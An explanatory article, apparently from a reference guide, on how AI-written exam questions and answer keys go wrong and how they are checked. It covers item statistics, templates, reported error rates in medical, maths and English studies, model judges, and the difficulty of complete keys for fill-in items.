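# Can AI-written exam questions and answer keys be trusted, and how are they checked?

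## What must be true of an exam question and its answer key?

An exam item is a question together with everything a marker needs to score it: the options, if there are any, the answer key, and the rule for awarding marks. Until recently, people wrote nearly all exam items. Teachers, universities and testing companies now also use language models to draft both questions and keys. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Whether its items deserve trust depends on the requirements any exam item should meet, most of which test developers worked out long before language models existed.

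### The parts of an item

Here is a multiple-choice item from school algebra.

> For all x, (3x + 2)(4) = ?
>
> A. 12x + 2
> B. 3x + 6
> C. 3x + 8
> D. 12x + 8
> E. 24x

The first line is the stem, which states the question. D is the key, the answer that earns the mark. The other four options are distractors, and each matches a mistake students make. Multiplying only the first term by 4 gives A, adding the 4 gives B, multiplying only the second term gives C, and multiplying all the numbers together gives E. The design comes from *The Comparability of the Statistical Characteristics of Test Items* (Meisner, Luecht and Reckase, 1993), a report from the American testing company ACT.

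A short-answer item has no options, so its key is often a list. "Name one country that shares a land border with Switzerland" has five acceptable answers: Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Liechtenstein. The marking rule gives one mark for any of them. If the writer leaves out Liechtenstein, the key has an omission, and a student who gives that answer loses a mark they should have earned. If the writer includes Slovenia, the key has an over-inclusion, and a wrong answer earns a mark. Either error makes the item miskeyed, as the algebra item would be if its key were C.

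### Why a correct key is not enough

A trustworthy exam question has a correct answer key and no other option that a competent person could defend. It tests what the course taught or the job requires, at a difficulty that suits the group. Strong students also get it right more often than weak ones. A question can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

The first two conditions are nearly the same in algebra, but they can differ in medicine. ACVIM's *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025), written for a veterinary specialty board, require correct answers to be "absolutely correct". The National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops tests for American medical licensing, has a looser standard. Its manual, *Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021), describes a man with spreading weakness after a respiratory infection and lists five diagnoses. None is wholly wrong,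 but the key is Guillain-Barré syndrome because experts would all agree that it is the most likely.

That standard works only when the options lie on a single scale, here from least to most likely. The same manual gives a counterexample that asks students whether the incidence of cystic fibrosis is 1 in 2,000. Experts would want to know which country and ethnic groups the figure refers to. Until the stem specifies these, neither "true" nor "false" is a safe key. Billings and colleagues report that reviewers quite often change the keys of true-false items.

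An item can also be bad even when its key is correct. In another example from the manual, a man with a history of heavy drinking is confused and agitated, and says he experiences the world as unreal. The student must pick the term for this symptom from depersonalization, derailment, derealization, focal memory deficit and signal anxiety. Derealization is correct and no other option is defensible. An expert who checked only the key would therefore pass the item, even though a student who has never studied psychiatry can answer it by matching "unreal" to "derealization".

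This flaw weakens validity, which is how well the evidence supports the use made of test scores. A mark for spotting a repeated syllable is poor evidence of psychiatric knowledge. A whole test can also lack validity. An exam in general medical practice made up entirely of heart questions would support no conclusion about general practice, even if every answer in the key were correct.

### Difficulty and discrimination

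Two numbers summarise students' results on an item. Difficulty, written p, is the proportion of test-takers who answer correctly, so despite the name, a high p means an easy item. Discrimination measures how much more often strong test-takers get the item right than weak ones, and there are two common ways to calculate it.

Suppose ten students take an eleven-item quiz that includes the algebra item. The table lists them in order of their scores on the other ten items and shows a correct answer to the algebra item as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

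| Student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the other ten items | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Algebra item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the ten answered correctly, so p = 6/10 = 0.60.

The simpler measure of discrimination is p among the top scorers minus p among the bottom scorers. ExamSoft's *Psychometrics 101*, a guide from an exam-software company, uses the top and bottom 27% of the class, here about three students at each end. All of the top three and one of the bottom three got the item right, so discrimination is 1.00 − 0.33 = 0.67.

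The other measure uses everybody. It is the correlation between the item and the score on the rest of the test:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the mean score on the other items among students who got this one right, M₀ is the mean among those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of those scores across the class. Here M₁ is 6.67, M₀ is 5.00 and s is 2.14, which gives r = 0.38. The two measures are on different scales, so 0.67 and 0.38 do not conflict. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses* rates a correlation above 0.30 as good and one below 0.10 as poor. A negative value means weaker students did better on the item than stronger ones, and a wrong key is one possible cause.

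Ten students are far too few for these statistics to be reliable. If student 9 had guessed wrong, p would fall to 0.50, the first measure would rise to 1.00 and the correlation would rise to 0.65. EdTech Books' *Item Statistics and Analysis* gives 100 to 200 respondents as the minimum that testing specialists often recommend, which is more than most teachers ever have for one exam.

There is no single right difficulty either. The University of Texas at Austin's *Interpreting Test Results* puts the ideal proportion of correct answers for a five-option item at 0.60, halfway between the 0.20 expected from guessing and a perfect 1.00. The University of Washington puts it at 0.70, citing a 1952 article by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Both figures are meant to maximize discrimination, or how well an item separates stronger students from weaker ones, but teachers sometimes have other goals.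 An item that everyone answers correctly does not discriminate at all, but the University of Illinois advises that instructors may keep it to confirm that the whole class has grasped a basic concept.

Good item statistics do not establish that a test is valid. Discrimination compares results on one item with results on the rest of the same test, so it can be high even if the whole test covers the wrong syllabus. The University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report* compares this to a scale that is always 10% off, which gives consistent but wrong readings.

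### Where a key comes from

A person can decide a key, a program can compute it, or a language model can predict it as text.

Human judgement is the oldest method, but it can fail on difficult items. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025), a critical review of ways to produce items for ability tests, cites evidence that human writers sometimes unintentionally create items with more than one correct answer when the items are too hard for the writers themselves.

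Computed answer keys grew out of a complaint by the measurement specialist Ebel in 1962 that making tests often looked more like artistic creation than scientific measurement. The following year Wells Hively developed the "item form", a fixed sentence with blanks and a list of permitted values for each blank. A simple equation with three blanks, each taking any whole number from 2 to 20, yields 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859 items. Fremer and Anastasio (1969) applied computers to spelling items in *Computer-Assisted Item Writing*. In *On the theory of achievement test items*, Bormuth (1970) argued that an item, like any other measuring device, "ought to be operationally defined", meaning that the procedure for producing it should be explicit enough for others to repeat. Later writers usually credit Bormuth with the idea of automatic item generation, though Hively's item form came first.

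The algebra item shows how a template produces a key. Its stem is (ax + b)(c). A program draws a from the whole numbers 2 to 9, and b and c from 1 to 9, and computes the key as acx + bc. It builds the distractors from the same three numbers: acx + b, ax + b + c, ax + bc and abcx. The stem and key share their variables, so the rule for multiplying out brackets makes the key correct for all 648 possible items.

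But the guarantee covers only what somebody has checked. The example ranges in Meisner and colleagues' paper allow c to equal 1, which makes options A, C and D all reduce to ax + b. The item then has three correct options, but the key marks only one of them as correct. This happens in 72 of the 648 draws. A designer can find the fault by checking every combination and fix it permanently by excluding c = 1.

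Items from the same template can also differ in difficulty. In 1992, ACT tried 16 templates, with eight items from each, and gave every item to about 426 students. The eight items were statistically indistinguishable in difficulty for ten of the templates, but not for the other six. In one of those six, students had to find the sum of the two solutions of a quadratic equation. Its items fell into two clusters, one that about 46% of students answered correctly and one that about 56% did. The middle coefficient was always 1 in the harder cluster, a detail that a designer could easily have assumed would not affect difficulty.

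Templates later spread well beyond mathematics, largely because of cost. In *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, Gierl and Lai (2013) cite estimates that one professionally written item costs $1,500 to $2,500 and that one computer-adaptive exam needs at least 2,000 items, for a total of $3 million to $5 million. Their example template, for a surgical item about hernias, has slots for the patient's age and sex, the pain, the location of the lump, when it appeared, and the findings. Constraints exclude combinations that make no sense. For example, a trapped but painless hernia must have appeared months or years ago. The basic template produced 256 items, and a version that also varied the sentences produced 16,384.

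The answer key to a hernia question depends on medical knowledge that physicians supplied, rather than on a rule of algebra. A person labels each option as key or distractor, and the program applies that judgement consistently across thousands of items. If the physicians are wrong about a treatment, the program will repeat the mistake just as consistently. With a template, reviewers can cover every item it produces by examining one set of rules.

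The drawback of templates is that they produce similar items. Gierl and Lai report that test developers call items from simple templates "clones" or "Franken-items". *Automated Reading Passage Generation with OpenAI's Large Language Model* (2023) cites this dependence on clones of narrowly defined items as a limitation of templates and uses a language model instead. A language model can write a question about a poem or a court ruling without anyone having built a template for it. Items then become easy to produce, and *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026) argues that the bottleneck moves from writing them to evaluating them.

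A language model writes the stem, the options and the key by producing text that is probable given its training data, its instructions and the words already written. This process doesn't ensure that the key is true or that the distractors are false. Sommer and Arendasy cite recent studies in which model-written items often had more than one correct answer, even with elaborate instructions, while rule-based items did not.

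Much of the research in their review concerns older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and accuracy has risen with each generation. Better accuracy makes wrong keys rarer, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a template can. Once someone has proved a template sound, every item it generates is sound. A thousand correct keys from a language model are good evidence that the next key on a similar topic will be correct, but someone still has to check it.

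Some developers try to have both. In one method that Sommer and Arendasy describe, ChatGPT helps a medical expert build a template, the expert corrects the suggested values, and conventional software generates the items. The expert's work on a single template then carries over to many items.

### Practice quizzes and high-stakes exams

The amount of checking needed depends on what the score is for. A practice quiz helps students study and counts for little or nothing, while a high-stakes exam decides a grade, a place, a certificate or a licence. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one question in fifty in both.

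A student who takes twenty-item practice quizzes will then encounter about two wrong keys in every five quizzes. Nobody fails because of them. The student may look the answer up and find the mistake, or may trust the key and learn something false. Learning something false is a real harm, and it affects students who know the least the most.

On a licensing exam of 100 items, the same rate means two wrong keys. If the pass mark is 70, a candidate who deserves 71 and knows the right answers to both items scores 69 and fails, while one who deserves 69 but happens to believe both of the wrong answers in the key scores 71 and passes. Neither is likely to find out, because candidates seldom see the key.

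Billings and colleagues therefore ask for high reliability, and for evidence that the test supports the conclusions drawn from it, when scores decide promotion, graduation or course grades. They accept less evidence when a score is one of several elements. By that standard, a lecturer's final exam is closer to a licensing exam than to a practice quiz, although the lecturer may be the only person who has reviewed it.

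## What mistakes do models make in questions and keys, and how often?

This table lists the main faults in model-written items, each with a short made-up example.

| Fault | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | What is 15% of 80? A. 8, B. 10, C. 12, D. 15. Key: B | The answer is 12 |
| No correct option | Solve 3x + 5 = 20. A. 3, B. 4, C. 6, D. 7. Key: C | The answer is 5 |
| Two defensible options | Which number is prime? A. 2, B. 4, C. 7, D. 9. Key: C | 2 is also prime |
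| Explanation contradicts the key | How long does a 180 km drive take at 45 km/h? Key: 3 hours. Explanation: 180 ÷ 45 = 4 | The explanation is right and the key is wrong |
| Outdated or invented fact | How many countries belong to the European Union? Key: 28 | The United Kingdom left in 2020, which made it 27 |
| Clue to the answer | In this line the poet uses an: A. metaphor, B. simile, C. allusion, D. paradox | Only "allusion" can follow "an" |
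| Implausible distractors | What is the capital of Australia? A. Canberra, B. Paris, C. Cairo, D. Tokyo | Sydney would tempt a student, but Cairo won't |

### How the faults arise

The order in which a model writes explains several of these mistakes. Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, used GPT-4 to write questions for trainee pathologists at an American hospital. Their prompt asked for a short case, options A to D, the letter of the correct answer, and then a justification, all in one response. The model can't go back and change an earlier line, so if it hasn't worked out the answer before it reaches the key, the letter it writes may be wrong.

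The same order can leave an item with no correct option. In a calculation question, the model may write four plausible numbers before it has done the calculation, and the true result may not be among them. The format requires a letter, so the model gives one. Models sometimes choose an option even when they are allowed to decline. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) reports that on questions with no correct option, GPT-5-mini still chose an answer 14% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 52%.

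The model writes the explanation last, after it has given the key. If the key is wrong and the model then does the calculation correctly, the explanation will contradict the key. But if the model argues for the key it gave, the explanation will be wrong too, and a teacher who compares the two will see no conflict. An explanation that agrees with the key is therefore weak evidence that the key is right. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they start on the item, so they can work out the answer first.

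A good distractor resembles the correct answer closely enough to tempt a student, but the closer it gets, the greater the risk that it is also correct. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the small open model gpt-oss-20b, a question asking for the equation of a plane. Option A is 5x − 2y − 3z = 0 and option C is −5x + 2y + 3z = 0. Multiplying either equation by −1 gives the other, so they describe the same plane. Both options are therefore correct, but the key lists only A. Two reviewers rated the question mathematically correct, although they gave it a low score for clarity and it failed the review.

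A missing condition can also give a question a second correct answer. Another draft in *VeriMath* asked where a curve had a slope of −3, which happens at both x = 4 and x = −4. A later revision added the condition x < 0. A model can avoid this risk by writing distractors that are obviously false, but then students can eliminate them without knowing the subject.

False facts have other causes. The training data for the GPT-4 version in the pathology study ended in June 2024, and one reviewer there discarded a question because newer consensus guidelines were changing the recommended practice. Another reviewer pointed out that an option presented *erm(41)*, a bacterial gene, as a mutation. *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* warns that a model may present one region's clinical practice as a universal standard. A key based on that practice can be wrong for students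 in other countries.

### Favoured letters and long correct answers

Some clues to the correct answers appear only across a whole test. If one letter is correct more often than the others, or the correct option is usually the longest, students can beat chance without knowing the subject. Human writers often make the correct option longest because they add qualifications to make it clearly right, and a model trained on their questions may do the same.

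Developers try to prevent option length from giving away the answer. Ould Ismail and colleagues told GPT-4 not to make the correct option the longest. *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a set of GPT-5-drafted questions about tutoring videos, required every option to be within 20% of the average length. But few published studies measure how strongly models favour a particular letter or a long option for the correct answer when they aren't told to avoid this.

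All three multiple-choice items that Nguyen and colleagues print as examples have A as the key. This is weak evidence of a preference for A, since three random four-option keys would share a letter once in 16 times. A count over 100 items is more informative. Random keys would put about 25 on each letter, so fewer than 17 or more than 33 on any letter would be a reason to look closer. A program can remove any preference for a letter by shuffling the options, provided that the explanation doesn't refer to them by letter, but shuffling doesn't change the options' lengths, which can also give away the key.

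### The 2026 review of medical questions

The broadest survey of error rates covers medicine. *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education* (Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli, 2026) reviewed 71 studies from 24 countries, drawn from a search up to 15 February 2026. Reported error rates ranged from under 1% to 45%.

The review also sorted the studies by type of validity evidence, using five categories from the psychologist Samuel Messick. All 71 had evidence about content, meaning whether the questions were accurate and relevant. Most relied on experts' opinions for this rather than on trials with students. Forty studies related the results to some other measure, such as scores on a human-written test. Thirty-five looked at response process, or whether students answer using the kind of thinking the question is meant to test. Thirty-one examined internal structure, or how the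 items in a test relate to one another, and 25 considered the consequences of using the questions.

More than half of the studies reported no evidence on response process, internal structure or consequences. Expert review can't measure discrimination, for example, because that requires students' answers. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that models are useful for drafting, with reported time savings of up to 31-fold, but that the evidence doesn't yet support using them unsupervised in exams that count.

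Most of the 71 studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024. The error rates in these studies are weak evidence about the models that teachers use now, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which were used for the quizzes in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026).

### A 40% error rate and a 0% error rate

*Evaluation of artificial intelligence in thoracic surgery internship education* (Dal, 2025) reports one of the highest published error rates. Dal gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a list of topics from a fifth-year medical course and asked for 20 five-option questions with a key, without specifying difficulty or style. A panel of thoracic surgeons reached a consensus on each question. The panel had four members according to the abstract and three according to the methods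 section.

The panel found major errors in eight of the 20 questions (40%). Three questions had two correct options, and three had the wrong key. The other two contained false medical information and had no correct option. The panel found no errors in 20 questions that a surgeon wrote for the same curriculum.

Each exam had only 20 questions, so the error rates are very uncertain. The model's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates that would fit its result, runs from 22% to 61%. The surgeon's zero errors are compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Five of the model's eight errors were among the six questions on lung cancer and pleural effusion, so a different choice of topics could have changed its rate considerably. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two exams, but the study compares one run of one model with one surgeon, and Dal describes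 no attempt to hide from the panel which exam was which.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6.1-Sol-High, a 2026 OpenAI model, to write multiple-choice questions about financial events. The questions test the knowledge of AI systems rather than students, but the review was more careful than most in education. The model read a research report, picked out a fact and the evidence for it, and wrote the question, the key, three distractors and an explanation. A separate quality-control agent reread the evidence and checked the item.

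Three experts independently reviewed 126 of the finished questions. They saw the key and the evidence, but not the quality-control comments or whether a version was a first draft. A majority approved every question, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 97% to 100% for the share fit for use. The experts also approved all 42 first drafts they reviewed, so the quality-control step can't explain much of the success.

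The 0% is less impressive than it looks for two reasons. GPT-6.1-Sol-High had a document containing the answer, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 had only a list of topics. The sample also contained no question that the majority rejected, so the study can't show how reliably these experts would have noticed a bad question.

### Why the rates differ so much

The finance and surgery studies used different models, subjects, prompts and reviewers, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Other studies help separate the causes.

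*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about models because it applied the same check to several of them. Each model wrote practice problems for the same 20 units of an American maths curriculum. Three other models judged whether each problem was solvable, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. The share of solvable problems was 92.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, 97.9% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, 99.9% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The problems came without answer keys, so these figures cover missing information and contradictions but not wrong answers. The figures may also be slightly too high, because individual judges accepted some multiple-choice problems with no correct option, and nobody rechecked problems that all three judges had accepted.

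Older models did much worse in medicine. Ngo, Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 teaching text on pathology and asked for 60 questions. The question, answer and explanations were all correct in only 19 of them.

The prompt also affects how many problems are solvable, at least for weaker models. Tan and colleagues tried two prompts that asked for 20 varied problems at once. One raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of solvable problems from 92.6% to 95.4%, and the other lowered it to 91.5%. Neither made a noticeable difference for GPT-5.2.

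A model given a reliable source should invent fewer facts, but its questions still need correcting. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used Qwen3-Max to draft 160 questions from European heart guidelines. After automated checks, an experienced physician reviewed them all and corrected 40.

Rates also vary by topic within a single study. In Ould Ismail and colleagues' pathology study, reviewers kept 60% of the molecular pathology items unchanged but discarded 42% of the clinical microbiology items. In *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration Support Feasible Development of Curriculum-Aligned Open-Access Board-Style Questions*, experts reviewed 100 chatbot-written anatomy questions, 20 on each of five topics. They rejected seven of the 20 questions on the female genitourinary system as unusable, but none of those on the male system.

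The definition of an error can matter more than any of this. The table gives two counts for the same items in each of four studies. The maths items are Nguyen and colleagues' questions for the Vietnamese Grade 12 curriculum. These questions had passed repeated automated checks before teachers saw them.

| Items | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| 260 pathology items, GPT-4 | 5% discarded as technically inaccurate | 58% edited or discarded for any reason |
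| 100 anatomy items, a chatbot | 17% unusable, mostly for factual errors | 49% not used for any reason |
| 83 maths items, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b | About 5% incorrect | About 43% not ready for an exam |
| 126 finance items, GPT-6.1-Sol-High | 0% rejected by a majority of experts | 3% with an objection from at least one expert |

The broad counts include items that were too easy, off the syllabus or badly presented. Teachers need these counts to know how much work remains after the model has finished, but the narrow counts are more relevant to students worried about losing marks unfairly.

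Even the narrow count can miss wrong keys. The 5% for pathology covers only the items reviewers discarded, not those they kept after correcting the key. One comment reads, "Question answer totally incorrect as initially written". A question can also be flawed when its answer is correct. The teachers in the maths study marked "invalid problem statement" 14 times and "wrong answer" twice.

How strict a review is depends on how many people look at an item and whose objection counts. A single expert reviewed most of the pathology items, so one person's taste could decide whether an item was accepted. Li and colleagues rejected a question only if two of three experts rejected it, which protects against an eccentric reviewer but also overrules one who notices a problem the others missed.

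### Results for models released in 2026

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the largest results for 2026 models apart from the finance study. It used ten models to write English questions for American school grades 1 to 12, and a commercial evaluator, itself a language model, scored them. The evaluator passed 99.1% of 2,644 multiple-choice items from Claude Opus 4.6, 98.7% of 3,373 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.2% of 8,033 from Kimi K2.5. Pass rates were lower for fill-in-the-blank items, whose keys must list every acceptable answer.

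Part of the gap between the models may come from how they wrote the items. Claude and Gemini drafted every item and then criticized the draft as a hostile reviewer would. Only 27% of Kimi's items went through that second step.

These pass rates don't measure how often the answer keys are wrong. The evaluator applies more than 100 criteria, and no human expert checked its decisions. When it rescored some of the multiple-choice items, it changed its verdict on 6.2% of them, far more than the 0.9% of Claude's items that it had failed. Three other model judges, working separately, accepted 96%, 97% and 100% of a sample of 100 multiple-choice items. Serious faults are probably uncommon in such items from the best models of early 2026, but the evidence doesn't support a precise rate of one in a hundred.

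### How often are human-written keys wrong?

Exams written by people have wrong keys too, so a perfect key is not a realistic baseline for judging a 3% error rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of existing statistics exams in which several language models answered the questions. When no more than one model matched the key, the researchers compared the question with the original exam materials. They found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice items of a high-school exam and none among 48 items from two other exams, for an overall rate of 2.7% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 9%). The true rate may be higher, because the check would have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched.

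Official exams also contain outdated items. *Comparative Performance of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5* excluded three of the 120 questions in a spring 2025 specialist diabetes exam as inconsistent with current knowledge. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* dropped one of 15 faculty-written items because its key was unclearly worded and its discrimination was negative.

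Lesser flaws are far more common. *Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions* analysed 198 questions from medical course exams at the University of Navarra, apparently written by faculty, after excluding two for major flaws. Of these, 93 had technical flaws and 142 had at least one distractor that few students chose. For *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, experts reviewed 85 exam questions and marked 28 for negatively worded stems, such as those asking which option is *not* true. A study that counts every such flaw in a model's questions should also count them in questions written by people.

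Few studies put AI-written and human-written questions through the same check, and the results depend on the model. In Dal's study, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did much worse than the surgeon. In Tan and colleagues' study, 98.3% of the curriculum's own human-written problems were solvable, a higher share than for Llama 3.1 8B's problems but slightly lower than for those by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) compared official maths questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, with new ones written by GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same two models rated every question on 24 criteria. Between 1.4% and 2% of the ratings for official questions were seriously low, compared with 1% to 2% for the new ones.

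The official questions had already passed expert review, so many of their low ratings probably came from mistakes by the judges or damage from converting the files. If judges give sound questions seriously low ratings that often, their ratings can't show whether a model's own error rate is 1% or zero.

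## Why are keys for written answers harder than keys for multiple choice?

A multiple-choice key only has to be right about the options on the page, and the model wrote those options. If a word might or might not be correct, the model can leave it out. In a fill-in item, students supply the missing word themselves, so the key must list every answer that the language and the curriculum allow, including those the model didn't generate.

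### One blank, two kinds of error

Here is a made-up fill-in item for ten-year-olds.

> Write one word that completes the sentence.
> The other passengers panicked, but Maya stayed ____.

Suppose a group of English teachers agrees on five acceptable answers: calm, composed, cool, serene and unruffled. A model's key lists calm, composed, serene and quiet.

The key omits "cool" and "unruffled", so a student who writes "unruffled" loses a mark despite probably having a larger vocabulary than most of the class. The key accepts "quiet" but shouldn't, because people can panic without making a sound. A student who writes it gains a mark without having understood the contrast in the sentence. In an exam that ranks students, that mark puts everyone who was marked correctly at a disadvantage. In a practice quiz, it harms the student who receives it, because they go on thinking the word fits.

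Recall and precision measure how good such a key is. Recall is the share of acceptable answers that the key contains, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Precision is the share of the key's entries that are acceptable, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. A key containing only "calm" would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.20. Researchers often combine the two into a score called F1, which is 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision). F1 is 0.67 for this key and would be 1 only if the key contained every acceptable answer and no unacceptable ones.

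Which answers the key should accept also depends on the course. If the class has just learned "composed", the teacher may want only that word, but then the stem has to make that clear. Otherwise a student who writes "calm" has answered the question as asked. A multiple-choice version with the options calm, angry, hungry and careless avoids this problem because only "calm" fits.

### How the CLAIM pipeline writes an item

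Chen and colleagues, whose multiple-choice results appear in the previous section, produced their items with a pipeline called CLAIM. It takes a request specifying a school grade, one of 755 American curriculum standards for English, an item type and a difficulty.

The model first drafts the item. For a fill-in item, it writes a complete passage, removes one important word, and rewords anything that would give the answer away. It also writes an explanation and a key meant to contain every acceptable answer.

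The same model then gets a second prompt, in the same conversation, to act as a hostile reviewer. It tries each answer in the key in the blank and deletes any that don't fit. It then generates three to five words an expert might write and adds any that fit to the key. The model also checks whether the words just before the blank give the answer away, whether the passage contradicts itself or reveals the key, and whether the explanation is accurate.

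Next, the commercial evaluator scores the item from 0 to 1, and the item passes if it scores above 0.85. Each later prompt includes three accepted and three rejected items, with the evaluator's criticism of the rejected ones. Software also turns the criticisms into correction rules, filed by curriculum standard and item type, and adds up to ten relevant rules to each prompt. One rule came from an explanation that said the capital letter B has "one round part" instead of two. By the final run, the collection had 44,844 rules.

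Chen and colleagues didn't report testing what each step contributes. Only two models wrote fill-in items both with and without the hostile review. With the review, the pass rate was 6.2 points higher for Kimi K2.5 and 3.7 points lower for GPT-OSS-120B, so it's unclear whether that step helps.

### Multiple choice passed easily, but fill-in items did not

In the final run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 items, and 97.8% passed. More than 98% of its multiple-choice items passed, as did more than 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Claude's pass rate was 98.4% for items that ask students to select all the correct options and 96.5% for fill-in items. Gemini's pass rate for select-all items was 98.3%, in runs that weren't all done under the same conditions.

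Keys for written answers seem to be harder mainly because the model has to find the correct answers itself, rather than because there can be more than one. Select-all questions can also have several correct answers, yet both models did nearly as well on them as on ordinary multiple choice.

The best comparison between models used Grade 12 fill-in items, with the same rules, standards and evaluator for all five.

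| Model | Passed | 95% confidence interval | Fill-in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.7% | 94.9–97.9% | 576 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 88.7–96.0% | 191 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 88.3–91.9% | 1,055 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.5% | 83.3–92.3% | 192 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 76.8–87.5% | 192 |

The gap between formats was sometimes much larger. In an earlier run with less developed rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 192 Grade 11 items of each type. The evaluator passed 99.5% of the multiple-choice items and 69.8% of the fill-in items.

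Better instructions reduced failures but didn't eliminate them. About a dozen fixed rules were enough for multiple choice. For fill-in items, the researchers expanded the core instructions from about 15 rules to 42, and Gemini's Grade 12 pass rate rose from 89% to 93.2%. Examining the failures by hand, they found that the stricter rules had cut over-inclusions from eight to three, while omissions had risen from two to four. Each round had only 10 to 12 failed items, so these counts suggest a trade-off but don't establish one.

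Wrong keys don't explain the whole gap either. The most common complaint about failed fill-in items was that their difficulty didn't match the label, usually because the blank was too easy. Models tend to write familiar phrases, and many students can complete "badge of" with "honor" without reading the passage.

### What a 97.8% pass rate means

The pass rate shows how many items satisfied one model judge. It would also be a good estimate of how many were sound if other competent judges agreed with that judge, so Chen and colleagues gave a sample to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B. The sample had 100 items of each type, plus 30 of each type that the evaluator had failed. The three models used simpler criteria and didn't see the evaluator's decisions.

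The evaluator had passed 96 of the 100 fill-in items, while Gemini accepted 67%, GPT-5.1 87% and Qwen 99%. Qwen was hardly a check, since it also accepted about 92% of the items that the evaluator had failed. Gemini and GPT-5.1 agreed in rejecting 9.9% of the fill-in items that the evaluator had passed, but only 1% of the multiple-choice items. Their main reason for rejecting fill-in items was that the key was incomplete.

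The judges agreed with the evaluator on 77% to 79% of the full sample, but that sample contained far more failed items than the real collection. After correcting for this, Chen and colleagues estimated a kappa of about 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

When nearly everything passes, two judges can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. Suppose each judge passes 97% of items. With a kappa of 0.13, they would agree on about 95% of items, compared with about 94% by chance alone. But when one judge rejected an item, the other would reject it only about one time in six, so they would mostly disagree about which items were bad.

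On the sample as drawn, Gemini and GPT-5.1 agreed with each other (kappa 0.40) about as well as they agreed with the evaluator (0.43 and 0.33), so the evaluator wasn't unusually erratic. Capable models seem to differ often on whether an item is acceptable.

CLAIM learns from the same evaluator that grades it, so some of its gains may come from matching that evaluator's preferences. The study also has no data from students. A school therefore can't use the 97.8% to work out how many keys are wrong or how much review the items still need. The finding that fill-in items are harder is better supported, because the gap was larger when measured with either Gemini or GPT-5.1 than with the evaluator.

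### Judging one answer is easier than listing them all

The same five researchers studied the problem under controlled conditions in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They gave models lists of 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one version the model had to list every word that satisfied the rule, and in the other it saw one word at a time and answered yes or no. A program could work out the correct set exactly, so no judge was needed.

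The table gives the F1 scores. Reasoning here means that the model could work through the problem step by step before answering.

| Model | Listing, no reasoning | Judging, no reasoning | Listing, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Without reasoning, every model was better at judging words than at listing them, even though it was given all the candidates. One likely cause is that a model writing a list has to decide on each entry, and when to stop, without going back over earlier words. The gap nearly disappeared with reasoning, which lets a model test each word before writing the list.

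Most of the laboratory results come from models working without reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about current models, which usually reason. But all ten models in the CLAIM study used reasoning, and fill-in items still passed less often for every model that wrote both formats. The difference may be that a double letter is easy to check, whereas no short rule identifies all the words that fit after "Maya stayed". The laboratory tests of reasoning didn't include synonyms, which would have been the closest match to a school fill-in item.

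### Missing answers are hard to notice

A reviewer can find words that the key shouldn't accept by checking each one listed. Missing words are harder to find because somebody has to think of them first. If the key for Maya's sentence leaves out "unruffled", nothing in the key points to the omission.

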